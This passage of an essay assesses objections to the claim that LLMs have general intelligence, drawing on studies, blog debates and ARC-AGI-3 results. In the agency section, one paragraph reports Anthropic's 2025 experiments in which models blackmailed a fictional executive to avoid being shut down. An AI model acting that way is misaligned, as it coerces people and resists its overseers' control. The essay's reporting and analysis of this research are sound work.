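| Red, red, green | 47% |
| Red, red, red, red, green | 48% |

The latest flash is green in every row, but the chance of red doubles because the earlier red flashes suggest that the lamp was in state A and the green one was a fluke. A good forecaster therefore has to consider the earlier flashes too. An LLM has a harder task because it isn't given the probabilities and has to work them out from the sequence.

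Dai and colleagues generated sequences from 234 such processes, some with as many as 64 hidden states, and had openly available LLMs predict the next symbol without extra training. In most conditions the models' accuracy approached that of a calculation using the true probabilities. The models also did better than Baum–Welch, a standard statistical method for estimating the probabilities from data. They did worst when the process was very random or slow to change state, conditions that make prediction harder for any method.

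The researchers then tried real data. In one experiment, mice saw a signal on the left or right of a screen, turned a wheel to choose a side and got water if they were correct. Given more than 1,000 earlier trials, an LLM predicted the mice's choices with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a model that neuroscientists had designed for the purpose. In another experiment, rats saw no signal and had to learn from rewards which side was currently better. The LLM did much worse than a specialised program on this task, and giving it more data barely helped.

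The models cannot have memorised the answers, because the researchers had just generated the sequences at random. They must have learnt some general method of finding patterns, which refutes the claim that they only stitch together pieces of text they have seen. The result is weaker evidence against the view that models can only find statistical patterns, since every task in the study involved finding such patterns.

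The second study is weaker than its conclusions suggest. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared a small model trained on text and computer code with one of the same size trained on text alone. If training on code improves reasoning about other subjects, the model has presumably learnt something more general than code. The model trained on code scored higher on logic (40.9% against 36.4%) and analogies (36.1% against 32.2%), and almost the same on science. But the two logic scores are exactly what 9 and 8 correct answers out of 22 would give, so the improvement was probably a single question. The model trained on code also had about 50% more training data. After the researchers trained the models further to follow instructions, the one that had seen code at both stages scored 27% on analogies, against 30% for the one that had never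 seen any.

Results on new problems, such as the 2025 olympiad problems and the games in ARC-AGI-3, are better evidence. Contributors to Leiter Reports discussed this kind of evidence in terms of interpolation (filling in between known examples) and extrapolation (going beyond them). One argued that LLMs can only interpolate. They might produce a Beatles song in the style of Webern, but there was no reason to expect an "Eleanor Rigby" or an original proof. Another doubted that the distinction is useful for LLMs. Texts vary in so many respects that a new one will almost always fall outside the range of earlier examples in some of them, so nearly everything counts as extrapolation.

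*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply by Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, makes a more careful claim. It argues that LLMs solved some of the problems the mathematician Paul Erdős left open mainly by searching through existing techniques and recombining them, and that some of these problems had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were hard. That was fair at the time. One contributor to Leiter Reports quoted researchers who had found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper already answered one of the problems. But the Riemann hypothesis is not obscure, and if recombining known ideas was enough to prove it, recombination is not a serious limitation.

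The objection's prediction that LLMs must fail on new problems is false, but they may still fail more often when a problem looks unfamiliar. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asks why AI systems answer a question perfectly in one wording and struggle with another that means the same to a person. The wording should have little effect on a system that understood the question, but it would affect one that depended on resemblance to its training data. LLMs probably rely on both understanding and resemblance, to a degree that varies by task.

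### Models of the world

Critics who say that LLMs lack a world model think these systems have learnt which statements follow which, without any representation of the situation that the statements describe. On this view, an LLM is like a taxi driver who has memorised thousands of routes but hasn't learnt the map. On an ordinary day, passengers can't tell this driver from one who has learnt the map, but when the police close a street, only the driver who knows the map can find a way round.

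Chen and colleagues answer with an undemanding definition of a world model, which requires "only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed" (quoted by Ali Hasan at Daily Nous). By this definition, a system that can answer counterfactual questions has a world model. Hasan objected that this ignores John Searle's argument that a system could give all the right answers by following rules, without understanding those answers.

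The definition excludes the driver who memorised routes, so it is less trivial than it may look. It also excludes a system that has learned only which events go together. Storms tend to follow a fall in a barometer's needle, so such a system might predict a storm after someone pushed the needle down by hand. LLMs correctly answer that pushing the needle doesn't cause a storm, but this is a textbook example and the answer could have been in their training data. The definition is therefore useful only if systems are tested on new questions. It also allows a system to have a world model for one subject and none for another.

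A stricter definition would also require the system to have, and use, an internal representation of features of the situation. Researchers can test this by finding such a representation, altering it and checking whether the answers change. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) did so in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, a follow-up to their work on hidden Markov models. They gave 12 open LLMs sequences from 75 processes, recorded their activity at each layer and reduced it to its main directions of variation. They then looked for quantities that known prediction methods would use, and altered them.

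They found a small number of directions that carried such information and drove the models' predictions. Some of the same information was also present in earlier layers, where the models didn't use it, so finding a representation isn't enough to show that it affects predictions. The models seemed to use different representations for different kinds of process, and no single known method matched their predictions throughout. The results support the view that LLMs have organised internal states and do not simply react to surface features, but don't show that those states represent the hidden state of the process. Of the three families of method that came closest to the models' behaviour, only one keeps a running estimate of the hidden state, while the other two work from the last few observations.

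An experiment in the same study supports the critics. Dai and colleagues trained a very small, single-layer network on a process with three hidden states. It learnt to concentrate on the most recent observations and apply a formula very close to the best one for a window of eight. It apparently predicted well without keeping track of the hidden state. The lamp example shows how this is possible, since a forecaster who remembers only the last three flashes gives red a 47% chance and one who remembers them all gives it 48%. We can't infer much about LLMs from such a small network, but the experiment shows that accurate prediction does not prove that a system has a model of whatever produces the data.

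Marcus and his co-authors cite similar evidence from medicine. In a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues, AI models kept answering medical questions accurately when important information was missing, yet became unreliable after small changes to the questions. A doctor who gave the right diagnosis without seeing the scan would be guessing from the wording of the question, and a model that does the same is not reasoning about the patient in that case.

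The commentary's definition is still reasonable. People's models of the world also have gaps; many cyclists, for example, cannot draw a bicycle that would work. By the standard we apply to individual people, an LLM that answers new counterfactual questions in many fields has enough of a world model, even if it sometimes uses shortcuts. The stricter definition matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a model in an unusual situation, because shortcuts tend to fail when conditions change, such as when a street is closed.

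### Only words

Even a good internal model might represent only text. One contributor to Leiter Reports wrote that LLMs "have no notion of how things are outside of text", whereas people have to find their way around the material world. A person who tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would face the same problem, because the definitions would explain characters only with other characters, without connecting any of them to things such as trees.

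Chen and colleagues reply that critics underrate language, which the commentary calls "humanity's most powerful tool for compressing and capturing knowledge about reality". People wrote the training text about things they had seen and done, so patterns in the text partly reflect patterns in those things. Someone blind from birth can learn from conversation that scarlet is closer to pink than to blue, and use this to give sensible advice about paint.

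Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, reverses this reply, arguing that language compresses without knowing anything and that knowledge appears only when a reader unpacks it. Salvaggio points out that a person can give a talk on astrophysics without understanding the subject, and that the talk will sound learned to anyone who doesn't understand it either.

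This is a good explanation of why people find a chatbot wise or comforting, but not of results that no reader has to interpret. The program that checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not read knowledge into anything, and it would have rejected the proof if a single step had been invalid. Salvaggio partly accepts this for computer code, which either runs or doesn't. If LLMs can produce correct code and proofs, at least some of the knowledge was there before anyone read the output.

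The literal claim that LLMs deal only in words was out of date in February 2026, because many of them could also process images and some could process sound. Their ability to connect words with images was uneven. A contributor to Leiter Reports described a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked LLMs to draw a possum and label some body parts. They drew the animal quite well, but might label a foot "ear". Another contributor, who works on computer vision, thought this was an engineering problem. Developers had usually trained the visual component separately and attached it to the language model afterwards, and the component had learnt from captions, which seldom specify where an animal's ear is. This explanation seems plausible. If it is right, such mistakes should become rarer as developers train the components together.

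A subtler version of the objection still applies when images are added. Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs the blog, reported that LLMs decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. Judges write opinions that mention only the legally relevant facts and rules. According to the legal realists, judges sometimes decide for other reasons, such as a view about economic policy. Those reasons are absent from the opinions that a model learns from.

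Leiter is right that written records leave out much of what people know. But as one of the contributors replied, an LLM's mistake here looks like ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. Law students make the same mistake, and nobody doubts that they have general intelligence. Some of the supposedly unwritten reasons are also on record, because historians, journalists and the legal realists themselves have described them at length, and LLMs can learn from those descriptions. Still, the example shows that an LLM may lack depth in a field where practitioners seldom write down what they really do.

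### No body

Chen and colleagues treat the demand for a body as a prejudice in favour of flesh. They say that people would attribute intelligence to a disembodied alien that talked to us by radio, or to a brain kept alive in a vat. They also mention Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. They conclude that motor abilities are separable from general intelligence.

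Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, considered the charge of prejudice unfair. He knew of no serious expert who requires a human body, and said many experts call some molluscs intelligent. Conner gave a better reason for the objection, which is that general intelligence requires a system to receive feedback from its environment and adapt to it, as animals do through their bodies. He also complained that the examples switch from "general intelligence" to "intelligence". We might call the alien intelligent because it answers well by radio, without knowing how general its abilities are.

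The examples are also less alike than they seem. Hawking grew up able to walk, handle objects and play with other children, and lost the use of his body as an adult. His case shows that a person can keep general intelligence without being able to move, but not that anyone could develop it without ever having moved. The same is true of the brain in a vat if it once had a body. Only the alien resembles an LLM in never having moved, and no such alien is known to exist.

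One contributor to Leiter Reports, who was fairly sympathetic to LLMs, thought the effects of embodiment on learning were a more serious issue than the familiar complaints. Animals learn by predicting and collecting rewards, but they also have older and messier systems, including emotions, that affect what they notice and care about. This is a good reason to expect LLMs to have different strengths from people, but a weaker reason to deny that they can have general intelligence, since they learn from what embodied people have written. Even if people needed bodies to acquire that knowledge, LLMs may not need bodies to use it.

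Conner's point about feedback is the strongest of these, but a system can get feedback without a body. A coding agent runs a program, reads the error message and tries again. The best model of late 2026 learnt the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 by making moves and seeing what happened. These environments are simpler than a kitchen or a street, but they respond to what the system does.

Daniel Story objects that the commentary's starting definition is itself tied to human tasks, and his objection applies most directly here. He counts motor control among people's core cognitive abilities. If he is right, both the alien and an LLM lack one of them. Chen and colleagues would do better to deny that motor control is a cognitive ability of the relevant kind than to accuse their critics of bias. Morris and colleagues likewise left physical tasks out of their definition, and Hendrycks and colleagues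 left out several physical abilities. There is also an independent reason to exclude motor control, which is that if it counted, Hawking's illness would have reduced his general intelligence.

A test of AGI can exclude movement and still include tasks that people do with their hands. Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, one of the tests Marcus proposed, takes judgement as well as movement. Hawking could have made the decisions and told someone else what to do. A fair test for an LLM would let it watch through a camera and direct a person in the same way. If it gave bad instructions, its lack of arms would not explain the failure.

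### Waiting to be asked

Chen and colleagues concede more on agency. They accept that current LLMs do not form independent goals or start acting unprompted as people do, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user assigns a task. But they say that autonomy, though it matters for moral responsibility, is not required for intelligence. They compare an LLM to the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as a system that answers accurately, but only when asked.

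Conner was not satisfied with this. He found it plausible that any generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in response to novel situations and pursue those goals adaptively. Replying that autonomy is not part of intelligence does not answer him, because he was claiming that general intelligence requires autonomy, just as running for long requires oxygen. The commentary does little to show that general intelligence is possible without autonomy.

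A contributor to Leiter Reports argued that general intelligence requires agency. The contributor reasoned that generality means competence in open-ended situations, including unforeseen ones. Nobody has specified the task in such a situation, so a generally intelligent system has to work out for itself what is worth doing. An LLM, however versatile, only offers responses for a user to choose from, so in the contributor's view the general intelligence belongs to the user. The contributor also rejected the comparison with the Oracle. People believed that a god with purposes spoke through it, and on that belief it had agency and chose to wait for questions.

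The point about the god is true of the historical Oracle but doesn't affect the argument, because Chen and colleagues say they mean an imaginary system that only answers questions. The argument about generality deserves more attention, but it shows only that somebody has to choose a goal before intelligence can be of any use, not that whoever chooses the goal must also work out how to achieve it.

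People with auto-activation deficit, which can follow damage to certain areas deep in the brain, resemble the imagined Oracle. They may sit for hours without starting anything or feeling bored, yet they can answer questions and solve problems fairly normally when someone prompts them. They are severely disabled, but it would be odd to say that they lose their general intelligence whenever no one is prompting them. The parallel with an LLM is incomplete, because these patients formed goals of their own before they fell ill. Still, the condition suggests that the ability to think can survive the loss of the drive to act.

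Wanting something is different from judging what is worth doing. The patients have lost much of their desire to do things but may still be able to judge what is worth doing. This judgement is plainly a cognitive ability, and people need it when a situation is new and nobody has set them a task. Researchers can test whether LLMs have it by asking them what to do next. The models of 2026 were weaker at this than at mathematics. They designed poor tests of AI for METR, and they often disagreed with experienced researchers about which research proposals were better. On this reading, the objection is that LLMs lack depth in one kind of practical reasoning, and it has some force.

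The claim that LLMs form no goals is doubtful. Another contributor to Leiter Reports replied that reasoning models set themselves subgoals, keep track of which they have completed and return to them after reaching a dead end. The text in which they do this may not faithfully describe the underlying computation, but it guides what they do because it is part of the input for their next steps. Researchers have also built experimental agents that invent their own goals. The contributor suspected that companies could make their products more independent but chose not to, because customers want predictable systems and an agent with unpredictable goals would be dangerous.

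At Daily Nous, a commenter called Andrew asked about reports that AI systems had tried to blackmail their users. Someone replied that these were stories by credulous journalists and that they knew of no actual experiments. But Anthropic had published such experiments in 2025. Models with access to a fictional company's email threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being shut down, though no one had told them to. The researchers had designed the situation to make blackmail an obvious option, so the tests are better evidence that models can choose harmful means than that they have lasting aims of their own.

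By late 2026 the commentary's description of agents was becoming dated. Companies were selling personal agents that could browse the web, send email and make purchases through a user's connected accounts without a separate request each time. Acting unprompted shows little by itself, since a thermostat also turns on the heating without being asked. A more important test is whether an agent can find a suitable goal in a situation that nobody described to it in advance. An agent that books a train after an airline cancels the user's flight has formed a new goal, but it has derived that goal from something the user already wanted.

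Marcus and his co-authors say that LLMs lack persistent goals and depend on people to formulate their tasks, evaluate the results and correct the errors. The agents of late 2026 needed less of this help than those of February, but their final purposes still came from users and developers. People at work often pursue other people's purposes too, and a good assistant who sorts out a cancelled flight shows intelligence even though the journey is someone else's. The remaining difference is that the assistant also has purposes of their own outside the job. If lacking those meant lacking intelligence, an assistant would become less intelligent by being entirely devoted to the job.

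### A sense of self

Daily Nous includes the lack of a sense of self among the objections that the commentary answers. A sense of self can mean a conscious experience of being someone, which bears mainly on whether an LLM has moral status. A more practical meaning is more relevant to general intelligence, because a system carrying out a long task has to keep track of what it has done, what it can do and which of the statements it reads are its own. A system that could not do this would repeat its mistakes and take on work it could not finish.

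An LLM's statements about itself are poor evidence for or against its being conscious. A contributor to Leiter Reports noted that developers have trained LLMs specifically to say that they are not conscious, so their denials are not informative. The same contributor mentioned that attempts to build lie detectors for AI have produced some evidence that models "think" they are lying when they deny being conscious. The detectors are not very reliable, and there is another possible explanation for the result. Conscious people wrote nearly all the text that LLMs learn from, and when a speaker in such text denies being conscious, the denial is almost always false.

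Performance is a better guide to the practical kind of self-awareness. Models could hardly have completed the long tasks in METR's tests without keeping track of their own work. The contributor who described subgoals also pointed to research on the internal workings of LLMs, which suggests that they represent their own goals as well as other people's. LLMs therefore seem to have a working sense of what they are doing within a task. The models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested had much less of this sense across conversations, because they could not store new memories. That leaves them with at best a limited sense of self, but the same is true of a person with severe amnesia.

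Another contributor to Leiter Reports raised a more radical doubt, questioning whether there is a distinct entity that could be intelligent. The contributor saw no natural reason to treat GPT-4, GPT-5 and the chatbot that someone used an hour ago as separate beings, and suggested that companies had drawn these distinctions for marketing. On this view, the systems could just as well be described as a single mass of electrical activity, whereas people and dogs have separate bodies.

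This goes too far. A trained model is a particular set of numbers, which engineers can copy, store and compare with another set. Two models with different numbers differ in what they can do, whatever they are called. Two conversations with the same model are separate runs of it, as two concerts can be separate performances of one symphony. These distinctions do not depend on marketing, and they give us something definite to attribute abilities to.

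The question "what is it?" is still useful in assessing the commentary. A person's abilities, memories and history all belong to the same individual. But an LLM's abilities belong mainly to the trained model, while the memory of a discussion may belong only to one run of it. A product name can also cover several models and the software that connects them. Anyone who claims that an LLM meets the standard for an individual person has to specify which of these things they mean, and credit it only with what it can do.

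## Objections about how the systems learn, err and perform

The other four objections concern how well LLMs do things rather than parts they are said to lack. Critics say that LLMs need far too much data to learn, state falsehoods with confidence, have brought too little economic benefit, and have an alien intelligence that is strong on hard tasks but weak on some easy ones. Chen and colleagues mostly reply that people have the same fault or that general intelligence doesn't require what the critics say is missing.

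### Learning from far more text than a person

Children pick up concepts from a few examples, whereas an LLM needs an enormous amount of text. Researchers call a learner that needs less data more sample-efficient. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million by adulthood, assuming about 15 hours a day for 18 years. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of words or word fragments. Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference, though the low end of the range gives a factor of about 50,000.

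Chen and colleagues have two replies. The first, which Daily Nous reproduces, is that two chess masters are equally good players even if one took ten years to reach that level and the other took one.

The commentary is right about chess, since nobody could tell from the moves which master had learnt faster. But most people would expect the one-year master to pick up Go or Portuguese faster too, and might well call that player the more intelligent of the two. The example shows that learning a skill slowly doesn't make the skill any worse, but the speed of learning could still be relevant to intelligence, which Chollet defines as efficiency in learning.

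The philosopher Elisa Freschi answered at Daily Nous that the two cases are not comparable in scale. The chess masters differ by a factor of ten, but an infant learns to speak from far less data than an LLM. Freschi thinks the easiest explanation for this gap is that babies recognise patterns, while LLMs learn through the sheer amount of data. This explanation is too simple, because the models in Dai and colleagues' experiments found patterns in newly generated random sequences, but the size of the gap still needs explaining.

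In their second reply, Chen and colleagues try to explain it. They say the comparison ignores billions of years of evolutionary "pre-training", which gave people "rich inductive biases" before they began to learn from experience. An inductive bias is a built-in tendency to favour some conclusions over others, such as the expectation that a toy still exists when a cloth covers it. On this view, a model's training corresponds to evolution and childhood together.

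Patel doubts that evolution could have passed on so much. He puts the human genome at 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while leading models take up terabytes. (His figure is too high. The genome has about three billion letters, each one of four possible, so it holds under one gigabyte.) He thinks evolution supplied something more like a good learning method, and that the learning itself happens within a lifetime. His argument about storage is convincing, but it is compatible with what Chen and colleagues say, since a short set of instructions can describe a powerful method. It does mean that infants have a much better method than LLMs do.

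Evolution also doesn't explain why a model that has finished its basic training still needs so much data for each extra skill, when an educated adult can learn a new programming language with far less teaching. According to Patel, companies employ hundreds of experts to write examples and marking guides for a single skill, which may be as simple as turning old documents into polished Word files.

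Counting the sights and sounds people take in, as well as words, would reduce the data gap to roughly a thousandfold. But this extra data can't be what makes people intelligent, because blind and deaf people take in much less and have the same general intelligence as everyone else.

The other explanation is that models are too small, since larger ones learn more from the same data. Patel tests this with a formula from a 2022 DeepMind study, usually called Chinchilla after the model it introduced:

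$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where

- $L$ is the model's error in predicting text;
- $E$ is the error that no model could avoid;
- $N$ is the number of adjustable numbers in the model;
- $D$ is the amount of training data;
- $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that the researchers estimated from experiments, with $\alpha$ about 0.34 and $\beta$ about 0.28.

Making the model larger shrinks only the size term, the one with $N$. When developers split a computing budget optimally between size and data, the size term is $\beta/\alpha$, or about 0.82, times as large as the data term, the one with $D$. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same total error, and developers could use $1.82^{1/0.28}$, or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to ten. Both figures are too small for size alone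 to make up for a factor of 50,000.

The calculation applies only to models trained with current methods. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, proposes instead training extremely large networks on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, with much bigger adjustments at each step. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, neural networks are not inherently so inefficient.

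Patel gives an example that tests the commentary's criterion better than the chess masters do. He imagines a person who has to read every public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, before becoming a competent developer. We would say this person had a severe learning disability. Nobody would pay to train them, whereas an AI company can train a model once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. If this person lived long enough to master law, chemistry and Portuguese the same way, it would be hard to deny that their abilities were broad and deep, which is all the criterion requires. But we might still wonder how they would manage in a situation that nobody had written about.

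### Learning during a task

Patel's comparison is about training, so it leaves open how efficiently a trained model learns something new from a prompt or the results of its own actions. The designers of ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games, wanted to measure this efficiency and hoped their scoring would allow the first formal comparison of it between people and AI (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

A player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the aim. About 500 members of the public played first, and the median number of moves among those who completed a level became the human baseline. *ARC-AGI-3* defines a model's efficiency on a level as the baseline divided by the number of moves the model took, and squares the efficiency to get the score. If the baseline is 20 moves and a model takes 40, its efficiency is one half and it scores 25%. A model can therefore get a low total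 by taking too many moves as well as by failing levels.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, with OpenAI's own software around it, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The organisers had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learnt to finish the games. In its notes, the model described the games in a shorthand it had invented, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order.

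A system that learnt very inefficiently in training can therefore learn a new game more efficiently than a typical person. This is strong evidence against Freschi's explanation, because a player who could not recognise patterns would have to try far more moves. People may still be better at learning in less structured settings, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity of the real world.

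### Confident falsehoods

Chen and colleagues reply that hallucination is becoming less common and would not rule out general intelligence anyway, since people also have false memories, biases and perceptual illusions, and often assert them with confidence. The comparison with memory has good support. In a 1995 experiment, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 adults an invented story about being lost in a shopping centre as a child, and about a quarter came to remember it at least in part.

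Freschi objected that "hallucination" is a misleading word. In her view an LLM just picks the wrong statistical correlate, which is why its mistakes can be completely different from human ones. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a paper in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, likewise attributes AI hallucinations to several layers of technical weakness, beginning with gaps and biases in the training data. It contrasts this with the way human misinformation arises. Marcus, in *Humans versus Machines*, prefers the word "confabulation" and argues that human error doesn't fix the limitations of present AI. He thinks the aim should be machines that reason reliably about a wide range of things.

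Marcus gives engineers good advice, but a system can be generally intelligent and still need repair. It also matters little that machines and people make mistakes for different reasons. If a neurologist found an unusual cause for someone's memory lapses, we would not think the person less intelligent.

The Daily Nous commenter nikolasdi raised a more serious difference. A philosophy professor answering specific questions can say roughly where their knowledge runs out, and their mistakes will probably fall there. The commenter thought an LLM's mistakes were completely unpredictable. If that were true, LLMs would lack the ability to notice when they don't know something, which almost everyone has to some degree.

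Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures one part of this ability with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. The rest are questions on which the model declined to answer. This is different from the share of all its answers that are false, as two invented models with 100 questions each show:

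| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a lot, usually guesses | 80 | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Knows little, usually declines | 20 | 16 | 64 | 20% |

Both models make 16 false statements, but one model's rate is four times the other's. The rate measures how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, so it tests the commenter's claim quite well, though it is a poor guide to how often a user will read something false.

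Models differed widely in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis reported that, when they did not have the right answer, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 50%, Gemini 4 Carbon 11% and Gemini 4 Argon 4%. Argon declined to answer in the other 96% of cases. LLMs can therefore recognise the limits of their knowledge, at least on short factual questions, and the commenter's claim is too strong. But two of the best models available guessed at least half the time when they did not have the right answer.

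These figures also complicate the claim that hallucination is becoming less common. Carbon is newer and more capable than Argon but guessed nearly three times as often. Developers' training choices probably affect hallucination more than general progress does. If a test gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can raise the score but never lower it.

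### Too little economic benefit

Some critics argue that if machines had human-level intelligence, the effects would be visible in the economy by now. In Johnson's summary, Chen and colleagues reply that speed, efficiency and profitability may result from general intelligence but don't define it. This is plainly right as a point about definitions, since people don't become less intelligent when they retire.

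The objection is stronger as an argument about evidence. Employers pay for most of the cognitive abilities people have. If a cheap system had those abilities in breadth and depth, one would expect employers to use it widely and productivity to rise. A small effect might mean that the abilities are shallower than test results suggest.

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks in the American economy and would be worth using for about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. At an average cost saving of about 14% on those tasks, productivity would rise by roughly 0.66% over the decade.

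This is a forecast of how much businesses will use AI, and it relies on studies of early models. The result is also sensitive to the assumptions, since the same calculation would give almost 2.9% if it became worthwhile to use AI for all of the tasks it could affect. Even a correct forecast of slow adoption would be weak evidence about ability, because businesses take a long time to reorganise around a new technology. American factories gained little from electricity until the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations opened.

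Studies of workers using AI have had mixed results. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant helped customer-support staff resolve about 15% more problems an hour, with large gains for beginners and little for the most experienced. But METR found that experienced programmers working on projects they knew well took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them. Those tools were far less capable than the ones of late 2026, as the growth in METR's time horizons shows. Both studies also measure how well people work with AI, which is not a direct measure of the AI's intelligence, since even a very intelligent new colleague can slow down an experienced team.

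A test of actual work is more relevant. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* reported in July 2026 that popular models had scored below 25% when researchers at Berkeley tested them on job tasks from more than 50 industries. OpenAI had claimed that the best models were "already approaching the quality of work produced by industry experts" on some economically valuable tasks. Melanie Mitchell, who quotes this claim in The Yale Review, objects that such comparisons rest on benchmarks and not on long observation in real workplaces.

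The Berkeley result is a good reason not to hand over whole jobs to the models of mid-2026. It counts less against them by the commentary's standard, because nobody can do the work of 50 industries. A good accountant who attempted tasks from all of them would probably score very low too. But the accountant could do at least one job well, so a model's scores in its best few industries would be a better measure of its depth than its average over all of them.

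High profits would not settle the question either. Patel thinks AI companies' growing revenue shows that their models are very valuable, but he attributes this to developers training them in advance on common office tasks. Other jobs bring unfamiliar problems every day. Patel counts software engineering among them and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. If he is right, a company could earn a great deal from skills it had bought with data, in Chollet's sense, and its profits would be weak evidence of how well its models handle new problems.

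### Strong on hard tasks, weak on easy ones

Chen and colleagues largely accept that machine intelligence is alien, and their criterion doesn't require a system to resemble a person. They write that the machines Turing envisioned have arrived in a form "both more alien and more human than anyone imagined". Duraisamy, in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, found the commentary excellent but wanted to add the word "jagged", because the models perform like experts at some cognitive tasks and fail at others.

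This matters, Mitchell explains, because in people one skill often predicts similar skills. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add up a shopping bill, so an examiner needn't check. With AI, such predictions often fail. Mitchell cites research at Apple in which models did much worse on simple problems after the researchers added irrelevant details. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, whatever the size of the kiwis.

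This weakens the commentary's cascade of evidence more than it weakens the criterion. In a cascade, success at a higher level is supposed to make success at the lower levels more credible. If a system can win an olympiad medal and still fail the word problem about Oliver's kiwis, researchers have to test the lower-level abilities separately.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measures how much the results of 21 models depend on wording, using several sets of questions, each worded in different ways. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, the median model had an accuracy of 93.8%, but it answered only 77.8% of the problems correctly in every wording and 97.8% in at least one. When it failed a problem in the original wording, it answered correctly in some other wording 64% of the time. Such a model can do the sum but doesn't always identify it as the one the question needs.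 The same could be said of many pupils, but few adults would fail a problem this simple because its wording had changed.

### Does the common floor still exclude LLMs?

Failures on easy tasks bear directly on the common floor, the abilities that almost every person has. The games of ARC-AGI-3 were a clear example in March 2026, when people could solve all of them and the best models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* put the record at only 1.5% around the beginning of June. The picture then changed within months:

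| When (2026) | Model | Standard software | Software adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models at the launch | Under 1% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The November figures come from two reviews by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes ARC Prize for the Astra results.

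The two columns differ because of the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines it as the software around a model that determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests. The standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes. OpenAI's version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published in July 2026 before Astra came out, describes the effect of the same two changes on GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official software, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's settings.

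Memory seems to matter more here than reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's harness even with reasoning effort set to "none", far above its score with the standard harness at maximum effort.

ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. That harness is also fairer for comparing different companies' models, but the adapted one is fairer for comparing a model with people, because a human player remembers what they were thinking a move ago and it would be strange to test their intelligence without that memory. With the adapted harness, credit for the 100% belongs to the model and its software together. Duraisamy would readily accept this, since he thinks that the biggest improvements often come from the software around a model and that judging the LLM alone is outdated.

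The model's success was also expensive. ARC Prize said its June test had 55 games. If September's test had the same number, the run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 a game, while human participants received roughly $13 for each game they attempted. But as in the economic case, cost is not part of intelligence, and the gap in ability on these games has closed.

The human baseline for the games was not quite the same as the common floor, however. Although people can solve every game, some individuals may not be able to, and the baseline came only from players who finished the level, so those who got stuck had no effect on it. A set of questions that nearly anyone can answer is a better test of the floor, and Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to write one in *Humanity's First Exam*.

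Their exam has 544 questions in 20 categories. One question shows a row of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. Each original had to be simple, relatable and surprising for a leading model to get wrong.

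Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and each got at least one of the four answers right in every group. But when a model had to get all four right, the average for the five fell to 85.8%. The highest score was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra. Weaker models were far less consistent, and one scored only 18.6%.

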